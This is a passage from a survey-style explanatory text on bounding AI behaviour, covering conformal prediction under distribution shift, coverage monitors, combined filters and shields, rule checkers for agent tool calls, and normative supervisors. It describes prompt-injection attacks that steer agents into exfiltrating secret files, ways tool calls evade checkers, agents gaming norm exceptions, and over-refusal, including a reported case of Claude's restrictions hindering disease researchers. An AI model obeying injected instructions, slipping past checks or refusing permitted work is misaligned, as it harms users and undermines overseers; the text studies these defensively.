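When data arrive in sequence and the true answers follow, the software can correct itself without knowing what has changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) replaces the fixed error rate α with a level αₜ that changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the level by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

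The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If the level falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. If the level rises above 1, the method returns nothing and must miss. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and this limits how far the number of misses can stray from its target:

|misses in T steps − αT| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ.

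For a starting level of α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181. After 100,000 steps, the miss rate is within 0.2 points of 10%, whatever the data. After 1,000 steps, the bound allows up to 281 misses against a target of 100, and over the first 100 steps it allows any number of misses.

This guarantee applies to a long-run average, so the misses can cluster in the weeks when correct intervals matter most. But when Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as chance variation allows. A fixed level failed clearly on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

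They also proved a result about short-term coverage, but it assumed that the user knows the size of the shift, that the data follow a particular kind of random process and that nobody retrains the model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these assumptions. Later algorithms, such as those listed in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), still update only after the true answer is known. They therefore suit electricity demand, which a meter records within the hour, but not a chatbot whose answers nobody checks.

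### Weighting prompts by similarity

Reweighting is difficult for language models because prompts vary in so many ways that nobody can estimate their density directly. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from prompts in the new domain, and uses the classifier's output to determine the weights.

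When the distribution shift is large, ordinary reweighting can give a new prompt so much more weight than the calibration examples that the method returns every possible answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration example. This keeps the prediction sets informative but gives up the exact guarantee. The remaining bound contains total variation distances, which they note users cannot estimate without the true answers.

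One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models even the median pair fell short. The study's new method raised median coverage for every model. The gains were largest where ordinary coverage was worst, and the prediction sets were only modestly larger.

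The method requires unlabelled prompts from the new domain and an embedding in which similar prompts lead to similar scores. Two questions about drug doses may have nearly the same embedding even though the model answers only one of them correctly. The two questions would then get nearly the same weight, and coverage could still fail.

### Changing a language model's settings

Coverage can fail even when the prompts stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) examined quantization and temperature, two settings that operators often change to save memory or adjust a model's behaviour. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one makes them more extreme.

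Lowering a model's temperature after calibration can exclude right answers that would otherwise have been kept. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, and calibration has set a rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.1. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the right answer's probability drops to about 0.06 and the rule excludes it.

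The audit covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, four datasets and 12 combinations of three number formats and four temperatures. The table shows average coverage, against a target of 90%, when the models ran with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst case | Calibrated on all settings mixed |
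|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On the fourth dataset, coverage stayed within a few points of the target on average. The loss of coverage also varied widely between models. When settings were matched by temperature alone, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts which changes reduce coverage most.

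If operators know the new settings, they can rerun the same calibration questions and compute a new threshold without new labels. If they know only which settings are possible, they can calibrate for each and use the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage under every listed setting but produces larger prediction sets. Neither method helps customers of a hosted model whose provider changes its settings without telling them.

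### Social pressure in the prompt

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), Hu and Su studied models that see other participants' answers before giving their own. They calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA questions that the models answered alone. When all the other participants then gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the participants disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

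Averaging the four models' probabilities did not help much, because the same messages misled all of them. The combined system's coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% overall, and from 87% to 47% on questions where it had been only just confident enough to include the right answer.

Pressure can also shrink the sets, which is dangerous if software treats a small set as a sign of confidence. Hu and Su tested a rule that acts when the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. When pressure had changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For a single model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%.

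Reweighting by question cannot repair this, because the questions are the same and so every ratio is 1. Treating the surrounding messages as part of the input does not help either if an attacker can keep changing them, because no fixed distribution then exists to compare with. Recalibrating on questions asked under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The rule then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original conditions. Recalibration also works only for pressure that the designers anticipated.

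### Detecting failing coverage in service

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the true answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic monitors on language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar items followed by 200 in which some or all came from a changed source. A monitor that measured how far each input was from earlier ones detected at least 97% of complete changes of subject, after about 12 items on average.

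The same monitor missed almost every change in how often each answer was the correct one, because each input still looked familiar. A test that compared how often the model predicted each answer with the usual frequencies caught 95% of these changes with the smaller of two models and 99% with the larger. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively.

An alarm shows that something has changed but does not measure coverage. In these tests, the change in answer frequencies did not lower the models' accuracy on average. Coverage can also fall without an alarm, which is worse. If the new drug doubles the model's errors, the patients' data and the model's predictions look exactly as before, and only the patients' later blood pressure differs. A monitor without those blood pressure readings cannot distinguish a hospital with 90% coverage from one with 45%.

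To detect a drop in coverage, a user has to label a random sample of recent cases and count how many of the prediction sets contain the true answer. Complaints are a poor substitute because people report some errors more often than others. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop needs about 270 labelled cases if coverage falls from 90% to 85%, and about 40 if it falls to 74%.

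Sampling more heavily where failure is most likely can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to detect it. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the tenth of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Ten labels from the least confident tenth would reveal the problem more than nine times out of ten, while detecting the overall drop as reliably would take nearly 400 labels spread over all questions.

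Labels also take time to arrive. If a drug's effect becomes measurable only after a month, the hospital will use the faulty intervals for at least a month before any such test can detect the change.

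## What is gained by combining several bounds?

Engineers often use several bounds because any single one can fail. Two filters may check the same text, or a robot may have one shield for avoiding walls and another for avoiding people. A combination can enforce more rules or catch more violations, but its guarantee depends on how the parts interact.

### When two shields leave no permitted action

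Together, the single-obstacle shields described earlier allow an action only if each one permits it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) combines shields in the same way. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, for example, a robot that does not know which of two map regions it is in takes only actions that the shields for both regions permit.

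Two shields together may leave no permitted action, even if each always leaves one on its own. Suppose a car must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to avoid an obstacle, but at 2 or less to avoid being hit by the truck behind. No amount of braking satisfies both shields. Running them in turn doesn't help, because if the first raises the braking to 3 for the obstacle, the second cuts it back to 2 for the truck. An emergency stop would also exceed the limit of 2. The car needs a fallback that avoids both collisions, such as moving into a clear lane.

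Designers can avoid the conflict by repeating the backward calculation for both rules together, so that the car starts braking earlier, while gentle braking is still enough. For control barrier functions, *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which several constraints always have a common solution in systems where each output has an upper and a lower limit.

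Shields on separate agents can also conflict. Two robots at a narrow door can each enter safely if the other waits, but if both shields permit entering, the robots may collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shields together, so that every combination of permitted actions is safe and each agent always has at least one permitted action. At the door, one shield could permit its robot to enter or wait, while the other would permit only waiting.

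Output filters are easier to combine, because withholding a reply usually breaks no rule. However, combining them causes more false refusals. Two filters that each block 0.05% of harmless replies may together block up to 0.1%.

### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities:

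P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

If each of twenty steps has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20%, whether or not the failures are independent. The exact chance is 18.2% if the failures are independent and 1% if they always happen together.

Multiplication applies when a violation gets through only if every filter misses it, and it does require independence. Two filters that each miss 1% of violations together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but up to 1% if they fail on the same inputs. If both have miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, they both miss with probability

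m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations for language models that judge other models' answers. The average was 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Two filters that each miss 1% of violations would both miss about 0.25% of violations at the lower correlation and 0.37% to 0.40% at the higher ones. This is 25 to 40 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because filters that err so rarely may have different correlations.

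Choosing the two most accurate models as filters may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those that share a developer or architecture. Agreement between filters is also weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error shared by all the judges from their scores alone. Developers therefore have to test the combination on known violations.

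### A robot that plans around conformal regions

One bound can also supply an assumption that another needs. A planner can keep a robot away from people if it knows where they will be, and conformal prediction can provide regions that contain them with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combine the two for a run of T steps with a total failure probability of at most δ:

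1. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's future positions.
2. For each recorded run in the calibration set, the software measures how far the pedestrians were from their predicted positions and takes the largest distance as the score.
3. It computes a conformal threshold C from these scores with an error rate of δ/T. This gives a separate radius for each time and each number of steps ahead.
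4. The planner looks for a path that stays at least ε + C from every predicted position, where ε is the required safety distance.
5. The robot carries out the first step of the path, observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan.

If a pedestrian is within C of the predicted position and the robot is at least ε + C from that position, the robot is at least ε from the pedestrian. Only the first step of each plan takes effect, so the proof needs just the T regions that look one step ahead. Adding their error rates gives T × δ/T = δ, and therefore

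P(the robot keeps its distance at every step from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee holds only if a suitable path exists at every step, the pedestrians behave like those in the calibration set, and the robot does not change their behaviour. It also needs at least 399 recorded runs when δ = 0.05 and T = 20, because each region then has an error rate of 0.25% and its radius would be infinite with fewer runs.

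In a simulation with three pedestrians and these settings, Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 calibration runs. The pedestrians stayed inside every region drawn at the start in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%. This is well above the guaranteed 95%, partly because adding error rates overestimates the chance that any region fails. Replanning at every step, instead of following the initial plan, lowered the average value of the objective that the planner minimizes from 414 to 367.1, because predictions for the near future need smaller regions.

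The researchers also drove a simulated car across an intersection with four pedestrians, and it broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs. The theorem does not strictly cover this test. The car drove for 60 steps, but the researchers had too little data to divide δ by 60. They divided it by 30, so the failure probabilities allowed at each step add up to 10% over the whole drive instead of 5%. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time. They also relaxed the distance constraint so that the planner could always find a solution.

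### How the robot's movement changes the data

Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a slow car and calculate a small radius. With that radius, the planner can drive faster and closer, and pedestrians may then step aside in ways that the recordings do not contain. New recordings would give a new radius, which would change the plan and the reactions again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) breaks this cycle by limiting the effect of each change of plan.

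They start with a radius large enough to be safe and record many runs with the resulting plan. From these runs they calculate a conformal threshold q, then set the next radius to

r_new = q + β · (largest change in the control input between the old plan and the new one).

Here β bounds how far another agent's path can shift per unit of change in the plan. Because the new plan itself depends on r_new, they also bound how strongly the plan reacts to the radius. Multiplying the two bounds gives a number κ, and when q is below the old radius the solution is

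r_new = (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ).

With an old radius of 2 metres, q = 1 and κ = 0.5, the next radius is about 1.33 metres. The software then records new runs and repeats the calculation.

In the experiments, each update had at least a 95% chance of producing a radius that is safe in at least 90% of runs, provided the bounds are correct and a plan exists. The chances of a bad calibration, up to 5% per update, add up, so a useful guarantee over 20 updates would need a much smaller chance at each update.

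In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, this method kept coverage at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. A single calibration gave a radius of about 0.54, and coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating without allowing for the change of plan also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. Lost coverage did not necessarily mean a collision, since the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car. In a test with six drones, every method avoided collisions. The five surrounding drones had also learned to avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's plan had little effect on the others.

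Other methods need different assumptions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would react to the latest plan and calibrates on the simulation, so the quality of its regions depends on how well it models people. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternates between planning and calibration, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. *CoCoNav* (2026) adjusts the regions as errors occur, but its bound, like that of the adaptive method described earlier, applies only to the long-run average.

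### Rule checks on tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund $40 on order 17". A rule checker reads each call before the tool runs and can block it, so it is a monitor in the sense described earlier. It works the same way whether the model made a mistake or followed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page.

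*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, run a different action or ask the model to reconsider.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) record which events may have influenced others, and write rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. For example, an agent might read a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then read a confidential file, then try to email the supplier. Each call might be harmless alone, but the recorded dependencies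 link the email to both sources, so the checker blocks it.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write rules in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A rule can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at least once, or has held ever since some event. The checker rejects a call if evidence is missing, and a machine-checked proof shows that its verdicts match the formal meaning of the rules.

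The table shows violations and completed tasks in these studies. In the AgentDojo rows, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, both with and without the checks.

| Test | Violations without checks | Violations with checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot (Wang and colleagues) | 0% to 78.6% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
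| Drug-safety research (Palumbo and colleagues) | 40 unauthorised data requests | 0 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| AgentDojo, prompt injection (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% of attacks | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Customer service (Sankar and colleagues) | at least 33 forbidden calls | 0 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap, direct prompt injection (Sankar and colleagues) | 57.9% of attacks | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |

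These tests mostly count violations of the rules that the checker enforces, so the zeros are less surprising than they look. When Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge conversations against the full written customer-service policy, it flagged 9.7% of those without checks and 6.5% of those with them. Some of the remaining flags were mistakes by the judging model, and others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

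How many tasks an agent can still complete depends on what the rules forbid. In the DTap test, the agents had permission only to read data, so most tasks that required a change failed. In the telecom part of the test, where ordinary tasks need no changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Checks can also raise completion. Palumbo and colleagues saw it rise from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes a similar gain to blocking calls that could silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to finish.

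Checking a rule usually takes very little time. Wang and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per check, and Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of less than one millisecond in customer service. Retrying after a refusal takes longer, and lengthened the average run in the drug-safety test from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. *VIGIL* (2026), which uses a constraint solver, takes 0.27 seconds per check and 4.38 seconds per run, mostly because a language model has to translate the rules first.

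### What the checker does not see

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee requires every relevant action to pass through the checker and the recorded facts to be accurate. Both conditions can fail between a tool call and its effect. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real use of the coding agent Claude Code. The tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text before they ran, so a checker that approved the original command would not have checked the one that ran.

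A permitted command can start a program that does something forbidden, so *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system. On a benchmark built around ways to evade tool-call checks, it detected 77.2% of violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%.

The rules themselves may be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into automatic checks, warns that a checker without judgement enforces a policy exactly as written, including its defects. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, one rule meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, even for watering a houseplant. Another failed to classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

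Even if the rules are correct and every call is intercepted, permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result. If a rule limits each payment to $100, an agent can still make fifty payments of $99. A limit on the running total prevents this, but only if the checker counts payments across all the agent's sessions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database. Neither query is forbidden, but together they can reveal restricted information about a patient.

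*ToolGuardian* (2026) includes rules for such combinations and classified all eight of its multi-step test cases correctly. However, its developers designed the cases together with the rules, so the test does not show how many unforeseen combinations the rules would catch. The problem also arises between agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, if opening a safe takes a key and a code, and each agent has one of them, separate checks will find that neither agent can open it, so the checker has to consider what the agents can do together.

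An agent can also do harm through what it tells the user, without making any forbidden call. In the customer-service and travel parts of the DTap test, attacks meant to produce a harmful reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without checks and 30.2% with them.

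## Can outside rules keep a model within common moral norms?

An external bound can only enforce a specification, so somebody first has to turn a moral norm into one. A tool-call checker can stop an agent from emailing a secret file because that act can be described precisely, but norms such as "treat people fairly" or "do not endanger others" have no precise description. They are vague, depend on context and sometimes conflict, and people disagree about them.

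### From a norm to a verdict

Drivers have a duty not to endanger others at a junction. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) discusses two written rules that cover part of this duty: a car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. A human driver knows roughly what "safe" means, but a program needs a limit it can compare with its sensor readings, such as "moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe", to decide whether the turn is safe.

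Part of the norm can get lost at every step. The written rules cover red lights but not, for example, blocking an ambulance. The one-metre test passes a car that turns 1.2 metres in front of a wobbling cyclist, even though the turn is unsafe. Even a good test gives the wrong result if the sensor reads 1.1 metres when the true distance is 0.9. A proof can cover only the step from test to result, and only if the readings are accurate.

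### Supervisors that reason about duties

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a normative supervisor, a program that checks a trained agent's actions against rules in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Regulative rules state what the agent must, must not or may do. Constitutive rules define what counts as what, for example that a car turning right counts as proceeding. Most regulative rules are defeasible: they hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. Permission to turn right can therefore lift a ban on proceeding without obliging the car to turn.

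The shields described earlier use linear temporal logic, which suits simple safety rules. But some duties arise only because the agent has broken another one, such as the duty to stop and help after causing an accident. Neufeld and colleagues argue that temporal logic cannot properly express this dependence. The game used to build a shield also ends at the first violation, so the shield gives no guidance about what to do next.

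The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, a game in which the agent moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a rule against eating ghosts. The supervisor receives only the characters' positions, the ghosts' condition and the possible moves, so the researchers had to define eating in those terms. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell to the north. Because the ghosts move at random, this definition also excludes some moves that would have been harmless.

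At each turn, the software does the following:

1. It translates the state of the game into facts.
2. A theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid.
3. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest learned value.
4. If no move remains, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks, and the agent picks from those with the highest score.

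The agent in the table had learned to hunt scared ghosts. It played 1,000 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter a power pellet's cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

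The simple ban nearly eliminated ghost-eating and hardly affected how often the agent won. The supervisor logs every violation, and almost all the remaining ones occurred when Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these positions and dead ends with a ghost at the mouth are the only ones where every move breaks the rule.

The test also had a flaw, which was visible in the logs. In the version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor approved the move, but swallowing the pellet made it scared, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. The program's rules allowed this move even though it violated the norm behind them.

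The last two rows show the results of widening the ban as a precaution. Pac-Man can win without touching a power pellet, but he rarely won when he was banned from entering their cells. One reason is that the agent was trained without this rule. When the supervisor removed the agent's preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still until a ghost caught it. The wider of the two bans made winning impossible because some of the food lay inside the forbidden regions.

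These results show that the supervisor enforces its rules, but they reveal little about ethics. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first paper on the design, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms.

### When every action breaks a duty

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, imagines a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. The car may not enter the private road and may not reverse, so it has to break one of the rules. A supervisor that counts violations counts one for either option, so the agent takes whichever suits its task better. If another rule banned reversing near a school and the street had a school on it, reversing would break two rules and the supervisor would send the car down the private road.

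Neufeld tested this kind of counting on a game in which a merchant carries wood and ore across a map to a market. The merchant has a duty to stay out of dangerous areas and a duty to negotiate if bandits attack him in one. Unloading his goods counts as negotiating. The only route passes through a dangerous area, so he has already broken the first duty when the bandits attack.

| Action | Stay out of danger | Negotiate if attacked | Duties broken |
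|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Broken | Broken | 2 |
| Try to escape | Broken | Broken | 2 |
| Unload the goods | Broken | Obeyed | 1 |

An earlier training method gave the same penalty for any action that broke at least one duty. Under that method, the merchant fought because fighting let him keep his goods. When the penalty depended on how many duties an action broke, he unloaded his goods instead.

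The new method also looks ahead, which the original supervisor could not do. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected steps in violation over the whole journey, with later steps counting for less. Among these it keeps the ones that break the fewest duties now, then picks the best one for the task. On a map with more dangerous areas, the merchant entered one he could have avoided, because the way around it led through two others.

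Counting violations treats all duties as equally important, even when one matters far more than another. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line and mounting the kerb. Swerving breaks two rules and hitting the pedestrian breaks one, so minimising the count means hitting the pedestrian. Designers can add an exception that permits swerving to save a life, but only if they foresee the situation. Neufeld suggests weighting violations differently as future work, which would require someone to decide how much a traffic offence matters compared with an injury.

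The supervisor's logic also cannot express duties that depend on time, such as repaying a loan by Friday. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead penalise violations during training. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, they report that their method can handle both such duties and exceptions.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Some machines have a default action that breaks no prohibition, such as a weapon holding its fire. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that uses this default to restrict lethal action according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor checks each proposed lethal action against a set of ethical constraints. If the action is impermissible, the governor replaces it with a "null response", so the weapon does not fire.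 It also alerts the planning software, which can look for another course of action, and warns the operator that the action might have violated a constraint.

Holding fire does not satisfy every duty, since a duty to protect people under attack may require the system to act. The governor's output also depends on facts that are hard to establish in combat. A rule that protects civilians works only if the system can distinguish them from soldiers.

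The project got as far as a demonstration. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had developed a related governor for health care.

### Exceptions and disagreements

Somebody also has to choose which norms to enforce. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have any right to make that choice, given that support for ethical principles varies between cultures and over time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent whose advisors represent different stakeholders. Each advisor contributes arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the software determines which arguments prevail. This makes disagreements explicit, but somebody still has to decide which stakeholders get an advisor.

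Designers often have to write the norms and their exceptions by hand, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind an advisor's decisions. Exceptions also create a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms. For example, an agent that may break the speed limit in an emergency can benefit from causing one.

In a Pac-Man experiment, Neufeld and colleagues tested a ban on eating ghosts that no longer applied once Pac-Man had eaten one. He ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under the ordinary ban. Most of the increase came from ghosts the exception allowed him to eat, and violations rose only from about 43 to 55. The researchers think the extra reward influenced the agent's learning, but such a small rise in violations could easily be due to chance.

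### Leaving the judgement to a classifier

The plain-English constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers, described earlier, is also a set of written rules. But it doesn't have to define "harmful" in terms of positions and distances, because the classifiers learn from examples. A classifier can therefore cover much more of a norm than a supervisor can. For example, it may recognise a cruel message even if nobody could list everything that makes a message cruel. However, its decisions come with a measured error rate instead of a proof.

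A supervisor's decisions are also easier to examine and correct than a classifier's. Engineers can see which rule excluded an action and edit that rule alone, whereas a classifier produces only a score and needs retraining when its rules change.

Developers could combine classifiers with formal rules by letting the classifiers supply facts to a supervisor that enforces the rules. For example, a classifier might judge whether a customer is confused, while a formal rule forbids selling a loan to a confused customer. A proof could then show that the supervisor applies the rule correctly, but not that the classifier judged the customer correctly.

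### Can blocking too much cause harm?

Amer and colleagues, whose theorem shows that some rules have no exact filter, argue that blocking every doubtful output can also cause harm. A research tool might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security tool might exclude an unfamiliar method that would have exposed a weakness. These examples are hypothetical, but Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered US disease researchers during a hantavirus outbreak, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

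Amer and colleagues argue that high stakes make a missing warning more dangerous, not only an unsafe output. This is their answer to people who would tolerate no chance of an unsafe output when the stakes are high enough. Telling users that a filter exists does not solve the problem, because they cannot see what it withheld and so cannot judge whether they needed it. A filter might even block an argument that would reveal a defect in its rules, in which case a lack of complaints in the permitted text would be poor evidence that the rules are sound.

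They also argue that a filter cannot take over human responsibility. Even when a rule is perfectly enforced, somebody is still responsible for choosing it, examining what it excludes and changing it when circumstances change. Having a person approve each decision is not enough if that person has stopped thinking about the system's purpose. Overseers need the information, time and authority to refuse or revise what the system does, and blaming them after a failure does not show that they had any of these.

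Some strict rules are still reasonable because they are narrow and widely accepted, such as a ban on giving instructions for making nerve gas. Few people have a legitimate need for such instructions, and those who do can usually get them elsewhere, whereas a single misuse could kill thousands. People who disagree about what fairness requires can still agree on this ban, and enforcing it does not require a complete theory of morality. A monitor can enforce such a ban exactly if it covers a specific action that the monitor can observe and stop, such as an order for a listed chemical.

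An example with invented numbers shows how strong this case can be. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 5,000 requests a day and each refusal costs the user $10, or $50,000 a day in total. The filter is then worth having if it prevents a $1 billion disaster at least once every 55 years. But suppose one in a million of those refusals also withholds something worth $100 million, such as an early warning of an epidemic. That adds $100 to the average cost of a refusal, so the filter must now prevent a disaster about every five years.

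Amer and colleagues accept that a narrow guarantee can be valuable. A guarantee also need not let every harmless output through, because several outputs may meet the same need and one of them may be enough. They object to assuming, without checking, that refusals do little harm. The case for strict enforcement is therefore strongest when a rule affects few legitimate users and somebody examines what it blocks. For example, experts could confidentially review a random sample of refusals without publishing anything dangerous.
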